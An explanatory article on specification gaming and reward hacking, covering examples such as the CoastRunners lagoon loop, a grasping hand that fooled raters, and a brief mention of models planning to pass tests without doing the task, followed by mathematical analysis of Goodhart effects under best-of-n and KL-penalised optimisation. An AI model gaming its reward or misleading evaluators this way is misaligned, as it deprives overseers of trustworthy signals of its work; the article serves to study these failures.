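# Specification gaming and proxy-reward failure: how optimising a flawed reward raises the score without improving the work

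## Proxy rewards and what it means to optimise them

AI developers train and select their systems by scores, such as points in a game, ratings from users, or the share of software tests that a program passes. Such a score usually stands in for something harder to measure, and a system can raise it without doing what the developers wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

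In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent the company had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress round the course. The developers assumed that the points would reflect the informal goal of finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

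The true objective, meaning what the designers wanted the system to achieve, was to finish the race. The points were the proxy reward, a computable score used in place of the true objective during training or selection. In this case, a program could have checked whether the boat crossed the finishing line, but often no such check exists, and developers use what OpenAI called "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

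Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then. Whether a case counts as a failure depends on what one wanted from it. A researcher who is testing a learning algorithm can regard the lagoon loop as a success, because the algorithm found a strategy that scores well. Someone who wants the boat to race cannot. For that reason Krakovna and colleagues put the blame on the specification of the task and not on the algorithm. (They described the boat's points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. By OpenAI's own account the developers had simply adopted the game's score.)

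### Building a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good backflip, though most people recognise one when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned that recognition into a score, working with simulated robots and Atari games. Their method needs a policy, which is the system in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. It then runs in a loop:

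1. The policy acts, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
3. A neural network, the reward model, gives each clip a score. Training adjusts the network until its scores predict the person's choices.
4. A learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the predicted score. The changed policy produces new clips, and some of these go back to the person.

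The third step needs a rule that links scores to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores predict an even split. A one-point lead for A predicts that the person will choose A about 73 percent of the time, and a two-point lead about 88 percent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. Only the gap has meaning, so a reward of 5 on its own doesn't show whether an output is any good.

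The method is attractive because it needs little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model extrapolated from that feedback to score the rest, so the policy learned mostly from scores that no person had checked.

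Developers later applied this method to language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow users' requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. People now compare whole answers to a prompt instead of video clips.

Some developers replace human raters with an AI judge, and for mathematics and programming many use a verifier, an automatic check such as a test suite. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that human ratings, AI ratings and verifiers are all proxies. A policy trained on an AI judge's ratings inherits that judge's blind spots. A verifier that checks only final answers gives full marks to a correct guess supported by invented reasoning. Unlike a rater's judgement,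 a test suite's results are not affected by fatigue or a confident tone, but they cover only what somebody thought to test.

### Reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

An optimiser is any process that changes or selects outputs to raise the score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces an output y in response to a situation or prompt x, the proxy reward r gives that output a score, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that higher-scoring outputs become more probable. With π for the policy and E for the average over its outputs, the aim is to

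choose π to maximise E(r(x, y)), where y comes from π(· | x)

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone. A developer draws n outputs from the starting policy, written π₀, scores them all and keeps the winner:

ŷ = the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ), where y₁, …, yₙ come from π₀(· | x)

A larger n, more training steps and a better search method each make the optimiser stronger. Using a more capable model is a separate change because it alters which outputs are available.

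Researchers need a common scale for how far these methods have moved a system. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the optimised policy's output probabilities with those of the starting policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), summed over all outputs y

The divergence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Suppose the starting policy gave answers from a certain group one time in a hundred, and the optimised policy gives only answers from that group, in the same proportions as before. Each answer in the group is now a hundred times more probable, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If no two outputs tie, the divergence for best-of-n sampling depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

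KL divergence also serves as a brake. In the usual training of language models, developers subtract a penalty from the reward and maximise

E(r(x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the positive number β sets the penalty's strength. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, this keeps the model close to its training distribution, which is also where the reward model has seen examples. The divergence measures distance and not quality, however. A policy can travel five nats towards better answers or five nats towards answers that the reward model overrates, and the number will be the same.

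### Goodhart's law

The observation that a measure can fail once people target it comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money, hoping to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account published on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalled that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

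Goodhart stated this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. His law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The paper containing the line, *Problems of Monetary Management*, was reprinted in 1984 and is about Britain's troubled experience with the system of monetary control it adopted in 1971.

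The most quoted version of Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her study of the growth of auditing in British universities, and follows an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn about a student from it.

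Strathern's wording is much more absolute than Goodhart's. Goodhart wrote of a tendency, and he later called his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis, so the adage cannot settle whether a given proxy reward will fail. The mechanism also differs between monetary policy and the boat race. Banks, borrowers and officials knew about the monetary targets and had reasons to change their behaviour, and Goodhart noted that the authorities themselves had an incentive to make it look as though they had met the targets. In the boat race, selection by score was enough to cause the failure, without anything responding to a target in that way.

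### Three courses for true performance

True performance may rise as an optimiser increases the proxy reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The move was as unforeseen as the lagoon loop, but it was welcome because the program's objective, winning at Go, was what its designers wanted.

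With further optimisation, true performance may also level off while the score keeps rising, or it may fall as the score rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law and prove conditions under which each occurs.

"Apparent improvement without real gains" covers cases where true performance levels off and cases where it falls. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, likewise describe overoptimisation as using a metric to the point where more optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Wang and colleagues cite a stricter, formal definition of reward hacking that requires true performance to fall. A plateau would not meet that definition, although it would mislead a developer who watched only the score just as badly.

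A fall here means a fall from an earlier stage of the same optimisation, so a system can decline for a long while after its best point and still do better than it did before training. A single system can also go through all three courses in turn, and controlled experiments have measured such a rise and fall. The boat example shows a gap between score and purpose, but it does not show which course true performance took, because OpenAI reported how the trained agent behaved and not how often it had finished the race at earlier stages.

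### Where the errors come from

Some scores leave out a requirement. In a robotics task that Krakovna and colleagues discuss, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to miss until someone has seen the trick. Designers can also leave out a requirement because they make a wrong assumption about the environment. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which its designers had assumed the simulator's physics would not allow.

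Other scores are based on the right requirement but are wrong about whether an output meets it. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be holding it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the reward model's mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random. Unlike random errors, those caused by a misleading camera angle consistently favour one behaviour, so optimisation can reinforce that behaviour.

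A reward model can also wrongly score outputs unlike anything in its training data, even if every human judgement it was trained on was sound. It still gives such outputs a score, but that score need not match a person's judgement. OpenAI warned in 2016 that a learned reward might have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it changes which outputs the reward model has to score. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation as pushing the policy into the parts of the output space that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour, which they found prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

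These errors need different fixes. An omission needs another term in the score, a misjudgement needs a better-informed judge, and an unfamiliar output needs new judgements or a policy that stays closer to outputs already judged. In practice the errors combine. A rater who cannot check a technical answer may reward its confident tone, and the reward model may then extend that preference to answers far more confident than any the rater saw.

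### Exploiting a flaw without understanding it

Neither the boat nor the hand needed any idea that a flaw existed in order to exploit it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that simple algorithms found high-scoring behaviours "more or less by accident", and that training reinforced those behaviours because they scored well. In the boat's case, an early, half-random turn in the lagoon hits a target. The algorithm makes that turn slightly more likely, so the boat returns more often, and any variation that hits two targets is reinforced more than those that hit one.

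Best-of-n sampling shows this more starkly because it involves no learning. The model stays the same, and the selection step only compares the scores of its answers. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains something that earns it an undeserved top score. A developer who takes a single sample will get such an answer 1 percent of the time. A developer who draws a hundred samples and keeps the highest-scoring one will get such an answer about 63 percent of the time, and with five hundred samples the figure is over 99 percent.

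The effect can also occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites work by Zech and colleagues on networks trained to identify pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. The networks did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

Understanding can still let a system exploit more flaws. Rogero quotes reasoning in which OpenAI models explicitly planned to get past a test without doing the task. Search can have the same effect. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the specification, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer intended.

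## Mathematical arguments: why selecting on a flawed score selects its errors

Let V be the true value of an output and U its proxy reward. The difference between them is the proxy's error, X, so

U = V + X

Any proxy fits this equation if the true value V and the score U are on the same scale. The assumptions concern how V and the error X vary across the outputs a system might produce. An output may score well because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and an optimiser that uses only U can't distinguish the two cases. Keeping the highest-scoring outputs therefore raises the average error, usually along with the average true value. How much of the gain in score comes from each depends mostly on how often V and X take extreme values.

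### Normal errors

Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero. To find the true value one should expect behind a score of u, split V into a part proportional to the score and a remainder:

V = kU + R

Choose k so that R has no correlation with U. The covariance of V with U is Var(V), because X is independent of V, and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(X). So k has to be Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). For normal variables like these, having no correlation implies independence, which means that R averages zero whatever the score. Hence

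E(V | U = u) = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If true value and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an output that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it also explains why the top student in one exam tends to do slightly worse in the next. The score overstates the gain by a factor of two, but the expected true value still rises with the score, reaching 3 for an output that scores 6.

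Further gains take more and more samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the classical bound that the highest of n standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln n), and the average comes close to this for large n. If V and X both have a variance of 1, the best of 10 samples averages about 2.2 in score and 1.1 in true value. The best of 10,000 averages about 5.4 in score and 2.7 in true value, so taking a thousand times as many samples adds 1.6 points of true value.

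### One flawed output in a thousand

In an invented example, the quality of ordinary outputs follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy scores them exactly. One output in 1,000 is worthless, with a quality of 0, but contains something that earns it a score of 10. That is ten standard deviations above the mean, so no ordinary output will realistically score as high. A developer uses best-of-n sampling.

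If the sample contains a flawed output, that output wins. The chance that it contains none is p = 0.999ⁿ, and in that case the winner is the best of n ordinary outputs. Writing m for the average quality of that best output,

mean true quality = p × m + (1 − p) × 0

mean proxy reward = p × m + (1 − p) × 10

For n = 1,000, p is 0.368 and m is 3.24. The mean true quality is 0.368 × 3.24, or about 1.2, and the mean proxy reward is 0.368 × 3.24 + 0.632 × 10, or about 7.5.

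| Samples (n) | Chance of no flawed output (p) | Average best ordinary output (m) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 1.54 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 2.51 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 3.24 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 3.85 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

True quality peaks between 100 and 200 samples. By 10,000 samples, it has fallen back to the level expected from picking an output at random, while the proxy reward is at its highest. The proxy reward also rises fastest while true quality is falling, so a developer who watched only the proxy reward would think the extra sampling had started to improve the outputs much more.

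This proxy was exactly right on 99.9 percent of ordinary samples, so someone who checked 100 random outputs by hand would have a 90 percent chance of finding no scoring errors. The correlation between score and quality over ordinary outputs is about 0.95, which most developers would consider good. But the accuracy and the correlation are both averages over ordinary outputs, most of which best-of-n sampling discards.

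*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for true values that lie within a fixed range. If two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of their rankings, the average true value of the output that best-of-n selects differs between them by at most nδ times the width of the range. A defect confined to the top thousandth can therefore change that average by at most 1% of the range at n = 10, but it can dominate the result once n approaches 1,000.

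### Exponential errors and the plateau

Selection can also stop working without any rare, enormous error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent, exponentially distributed error with rate λ, which averages 1/λ and is steadily less likely to take larger values.

Suppose that a developer keeps every output with a score of at least t, where t is 1 or more. An output of true value v passes if its error is at least t − v, and the chance of that is

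P(X ≥ t − v) = e^(−λ(t − v)) = e^(−λt) · e^(λv)

The threshold appears only in the factor e^(−λt), which is the same for every v. Raising the threshold therefore shrinks the group of survivors without changing its make-up. Within that group, V always has a density proportional to e^(λv), so its mean is

∫ v e^(λv) dv / ∫ e^(λv) dv = e^λ / (e^λ − 1) − 1/λ

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For λ = 1 this is about 0.58, against 0.5 with no selection at all, and it stays at 0.58 however high the threshold goes. The survivors' mean score, meanwhile, is t + 1/λ. At a threshold of 100 the average survivor scores 101, of which 0.58 is true value.

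An error that averages 1 is large next to a true value that never exceeds 1, so one might blame the plateau on a poor proxy. Better proxies have one too, only later and higher. The share of outputs that clear a threshold of 1 is (1 − e^(−λ))/λ, which gives these figures:

| Rate λ | Correlation of score with true value | Gains stop at | Mean true value from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | the top 63 percent | 0.58 |
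| 10 | 0.94 | the top 10 percent | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.9994 | the top 1 percent | 0.99 |

The plateau hardly matters when λ = 100, because only 0.01 is left to gain, but when λ = 10, a developer who keeps the top tenth of outputs has already gained all the benefit available from the proxy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang define the weak and strong Goodhart effects by the correlation between score and true value within the top-scoring fraction α of outputs. As α shrinks, the effect is weak if the correlation goes to zero and strong if it turns negative. On the exponential plateau the correlation is exactly zero, so a higher score within that fraction does not predict a higher true value.

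### Power-law errors and decline

Whether selection keeps working depends on how much more likely a good output is than a bad one to clear the threshold, t. An output worth 1 needs an error above t − 1, and an output worth 0 needs an error above t. The table gives the ratio of these two probabilities for three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with λ = 1, and a power law under which the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x^2.5.

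| Threshold (t) | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

As the threshold rises, a good output's advantage over a bad one grows without limit if errors are normally distributed, and stays constant if they are exponential, which again produces the plateau. If errors follow a power law, the advantage shrinks towards nothing, because an error of 10 is almost as common as an error of 9. At a high enough threshold, good and bad outputs then pass at nearly the same rate, so those that pass are barely better on average than a random sample.

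El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect is strong in this last case. If the error follows a power law, with density falling as x^(−β), an error known to be at least x exceeds x by x/(β − 2) on average, an excess that grows with x. A worse output needs a bigger error to reach the threshold, so when it does reach it, it exceeds it by more on average. Worse outputs therefore get a disproportionate share of the highest scores among the selected outputs. In one case they plot, the correlation between score and true value is above 0.9999 over all outputs. Yet as selection tightens, the average true value of the selected outputs first rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to what it was with no selection.

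From the power-law case they draw a rule of thumb. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value over all outputs, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, a developer can then keep about the top half, and with 0.99, about the top 14 percent. Keeping the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule's accuracy depends on its assumption about the errors. For normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang put the limit at roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true value. With a correlation of 0.99, that is about one output in 50 billion. The same correlation can therefore permit keeping one output in seven or one in 50 billion, depending on the shape of the tail, which the correlation does not determine.

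The rule also concerns the correlation among the survivors, which can turn negative well before their average quality falls. In the one-in-a-thousand example, where the overall correlation is 0.95, the correlation among the survivors turns negative at about the top 9 percent, but their average quality keeps improving until about the top 0.8 percent. A developer who followed the rule would stop at about the top third and give up most of the available gain.

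Heavy tails in the true value help the developer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when true value and error both follow power laws and the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true value among the survivors goes to 1, because an extreme score then almost certainly comes from an extremely good output. When the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative, but this may require very strict selection. In one case they computed, it happened only when selection kept about one output in four million.

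Gui and colleagues unify these cases for true values with an upper limit and independent errors. The outcome depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. If the slope grows without limit, as it does for normal errors, best-of-n sampling approaches the best possible true value as n increases. If the slope settles at a constant, the average true value plateaus, and if the slope fades to zero, the average returns to that of a random pick. They also simulated best-of-n sampling up to n = 512 with heavy-tailed errors from Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped family whose power-law tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom parameter rises. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, true value rose and then fell at every level of correlation they tried. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512, though their theorem guarantees that it will eventually fall at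 a far larger n.

### Heavy-tailed errors and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling and thresholds are cruder forms of optimisation than training with a KL penalty, which penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Developers who use the penalty hope that a policy that stays close cannot fail badly. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that it can when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−cx), as it does for a power law.

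Their construction takes the starting policy and raises the probability of its most overrated outputs by a small amount. Suppose that the chance of a score above x is 1/x² and that the extreme scores are all error. The starting policy then produces a score above one million once in a trillion outputs. A second policy produces such scores once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise keeps the old proportions. This adds at least 10 points to the mean score (1,000,000/100,000). The KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.00015 nats, too small for any realistic penalty on it to have a noticeable effect. The mean true value hardly changes, because only about one output in 100,000 is affected.

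A higher cut-off reduces the required KL divergence further, because the new policy has to produce the extreme outputs even less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target score and any KL allowance, however small, some policy reaches the target within the allowance. If the true value is light-tailed, its mean under such policies approaches a level no higher than the starting policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, using "catastrophic" to mean that the optimisation achieves nothing, not that it does damage.

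With an exponential tail, moving a little probability onto very high scores cannot raise the mean score much without a large KL divergence. If the chance of a score above x is e^(−x), raising the mean by 10 points this way requires a divergence of about 10 nats, wherever the cut-off for "very high" is set. For light-tailed scores in general, Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on KL divergence also limits the gain in mean score, and that the gain approaches zero as the divergence does.

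Light tails also allow real improvement. If the error is normal, say, and independent of a true value that has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the mean true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for selection by threshold, where the error's tail has to fall faster than every exponential. (This extends a consequence of what Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, called the Regressional Goodhart Identity.)

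The heavy-tailed result proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Under an ordinary KL penalty, they think it more likely that score and divergence will both grow large, which may let the true value grow too. They are more worried about training under a fixed cap on KL divergence. A policy at the cap can still raise its score by making its overrated outputs more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by producing them less often or by lowering the quality of its other outputs. They argue that once the mean score is high, lowering quality is much the more efficient option.

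They then examined the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the Pythia model and for Starling on the Llama texts, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Because random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would move more than 13 nats from Llama's ordinary behaviour and gain a few hundredths of a point.

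This is fair evidence that catastrophic Goodhart did not threaten those two models within the range that search covered. It is weaker evidence about the models' errors, because Kwa and colleagues had no true values to subtract from U. They measured the tail of U and inferred light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores.

Tails may also vary from one prompt to the next. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) used one reward model to score 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts. They estimated the tail separately for each prompt and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This does not contradict Kwa and colleagues, because the scores in *Best-of-Tails* run from 0 to 1, and it calls a tail heavy when many responses score near the top of that range.

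### When errors depend on quality

Light tails are reassuring only if errors are also independent of true value, meaning that good and bad outputs are equally likely to be overrated. Kwa and colleagues concede that this "seems to be violated in practice". For example, someone who has solved a problem has little need to sound more confident than the solution warrants, and the boat that went round in circles scored well by doing that instead of racing.

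Modest-looking substitutes for independence do not rescue the result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the proxy is exact for outputs with a true value below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre outputs in between, it adds a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and cancel out on average at every level of quality. But a true value above 6 turns up about once in a billion outputs, whereas an error that lifts a mediocre output above 6 turns up about once in a thousand. Nearly every output with a very high score is therefore mediocre, and however high the threshold goes, the average true value gets stuck at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but normal errors still favour the best of the mediocre outputs, which puts it at 1.)

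Gui and colleagues prove a general form of this for normal errors whose spread varies with true value. As n grows, best-of-n sampling converges on the level of true value where errors are most widely spread. If that level is a bad one, the selected output is eventually worse than a random pick. In their simulations, the largest decline took the selected output below a random pick. True value rose and then fell even with one proxy that ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 83 percent of the time. The one-in-a-thousand example behaves the same way if the flawed outputs are harmful instead of worthless. If their quality is −5, the mean true quality at n = 1,000 is about −2.

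For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, that those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and that both are normal. With few samples the means decide the contest, so it helps if right answers score higher on average. With many samples the spreads decide it. If wrong answers vary more, their best score eventually overtakes, at roughly

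n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This turning point is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If right answers score 1 point higher on average, the turning point is at about 270,000 samples when the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is greater by 0.2, about 260 when it is greater by 0.3, and about 7 when it is greater by 0.5.

Yano and colleagues checked six reward models on 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, using 10,000 answers for each pairing. Right answers had the higher mean score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, a combination that leads to an eventual decline as n grows. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task and found problems much less often. The top eighth of the ranking was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all in programming. The range of n may explain part of the difference,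 since Gui and colleagues had 32 answers per prompt and could not have seen a decline that starts at a larger n.

One of the six was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the one whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. On the programming task, choosing the answer it scored highest out of 32 was about 17 percentage points less accurate than picking one at random. Light-tailed scores did not protect against errors that favoured wrong programs.

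Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported that optimising too hard against a reward model eventually lowers true performance, which should not happen if the model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true performance. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make an answer worse. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models they tested, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavy-tailed errors.

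Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases without assuming independence. In the first, true value and error are jointly normal with covariance c. The regression formula becomes

E(V | U = u) = u · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

If the true value has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5, each extra point of score predicts 0.67 points of true value when value and error are uncorrelated, 0.6 when their covariance c is 0.5, and 1 when c is −0.5. As long as the true value has the larger variance, this slope is positive and the mean true value rises without limit as selection tightens. The correlation between score and true value among the selected items still goes to zero, which would count as a weak Goodhart effect under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it benign because the true value keeps improving.

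The fraction can be negative if errors vary more than true value and are strongly negatively correlated with it, in which case a higher score predicts a worse output. Under joint normality, this holds for ordinary outputs as well as extreme ones, so a small random check would expose such a proxy. A proxy that predicts better outputs in ordinary use therefore cannot become harmful at higher scores.

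Their other case has exactly that danger. The true value is exponential with a mean of 1, and large errors tend to go to outputs of low true value, in such a way that errors overall follow a power law. If the error has to exceed x, the mean true value of the outputs that qualify is

(η/x)^(b−1)

where η is the smallest possible error and b sets how fast the tail falls. An extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so the same expression describes selection by score at high thresholds. With η = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 100 brings the mean true value down from 1 to about one ten-thousandth. Zero is the lowest value possible here, so optimisation drives the true value to its minimum, which is what Majka and El-Mhamdi mean by a strong Goodhart effect. In this example a lighter tail makes the fall faster: with b = 4 the figure is one millionth. The rule that heavier tails are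 worse therefore depends on independence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the mean true value goes to minus infinity as selection tightens. In this case, the true value has no lower limit, and worse outputs have errors with heavier tails. At every level of true value, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so the usual checks for bias and noise would not detect the problem.

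### Locating the turning point

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know the tail of the error distribution before optimising. In their view, nobody can write down the true objective, so nobody can compute the error or locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful. They consider the strong Goodhart effect a plausible default and conclude that developers need a fixed limit on how far to optimise.

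The weak part of this argument is the step from an unknown tail to a harmful one. Not knowing the distribution of the errors is no evidence that it is one of the bad ones, and the examples above include proxies that stay useful at any level of selection. People can also often judge an output without having a formula for what makes it good. For best-of-n sampling, Gui and colleagues need only a set of outputs that somebody has checked, which they rank by score to see whether true value rises or falls towards the top. They prove that average true value cannot turn down as n grows unless true value also turns down somewhere along that ranking. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had earlier given conditions under which there is at most one turning point, which may be a peak or a trough. A developer can safely stop at the first sign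 of decline if the turning point is a peak, but stopping then would be a mistake if it is a trough, because true value would later recover.

Maier and colleagues' argument is stronger when optimisation goes further than anyone has checked. A set of 1,000 outputs gives no information about what best-of-n sampling will select at n = 100,000, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve to values of n larger than the set. In the one-in-a-thousand example, a developer who measured true quality at every n up to 100 would have seen it improve throughout.

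## Mathematical arguments: which proxies are safe to optimise

Nobody can check outputs at every level of optimisation, so developers would like a guarantee that optimisation stays safe however far it goes. A perfect copy of the true objective would provide that guarantee, but developers use proxies because they lack such a copy. They therefore need to know whether an imperfect proxy can be safe.

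### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict definition of safety. Let J(π) be the average true reward that a policy π earns, where the true reward is the true objective written as a number, and let Ĵ(π) be its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) but J(π′) < J(π)

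If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. A tie under either reward doesn't make a proxy hackable. A constant proxy is therefore always unhackable, though it gives an optimiser nothing to improve, and so is a proxy that ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other useful proxies are unhackable.

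They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable. To raise the proxy score, the robot must clean at least one more of the two counted rooms, and it can lose at most 1 point by skipping the kitchen, so the true score can't fall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2 points.

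These results assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also choose at random, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen is no longer safe. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on average on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy above the better one.

The trouble comes from the way averages work. Take a single decision with three outcomes, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 10, 6 and 0. A policy that picks them with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C earns

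J = 10p_A + 6p_B + 0p_C

Always picking B is therefore worth as much as a gamble that yields A 60 percent of the time and C otherwise. Suppose that a proxy scores A and C correctly but gives B only 3 points, which still ranks the three outcomes correctly. A gamble with a 40 percent chance of A then scores 4 on the proxy, more than B's 3, although its true reward is 4 and B's is 6. If the proxy instead gave B 8 points, a gamble with a 70 percent chance of A would score 7, less than B, although its true reward of 7 is higher than B's 6. Only a score of 6 for B avoids both mistakes, and that makes the proxy identical to the true reward.

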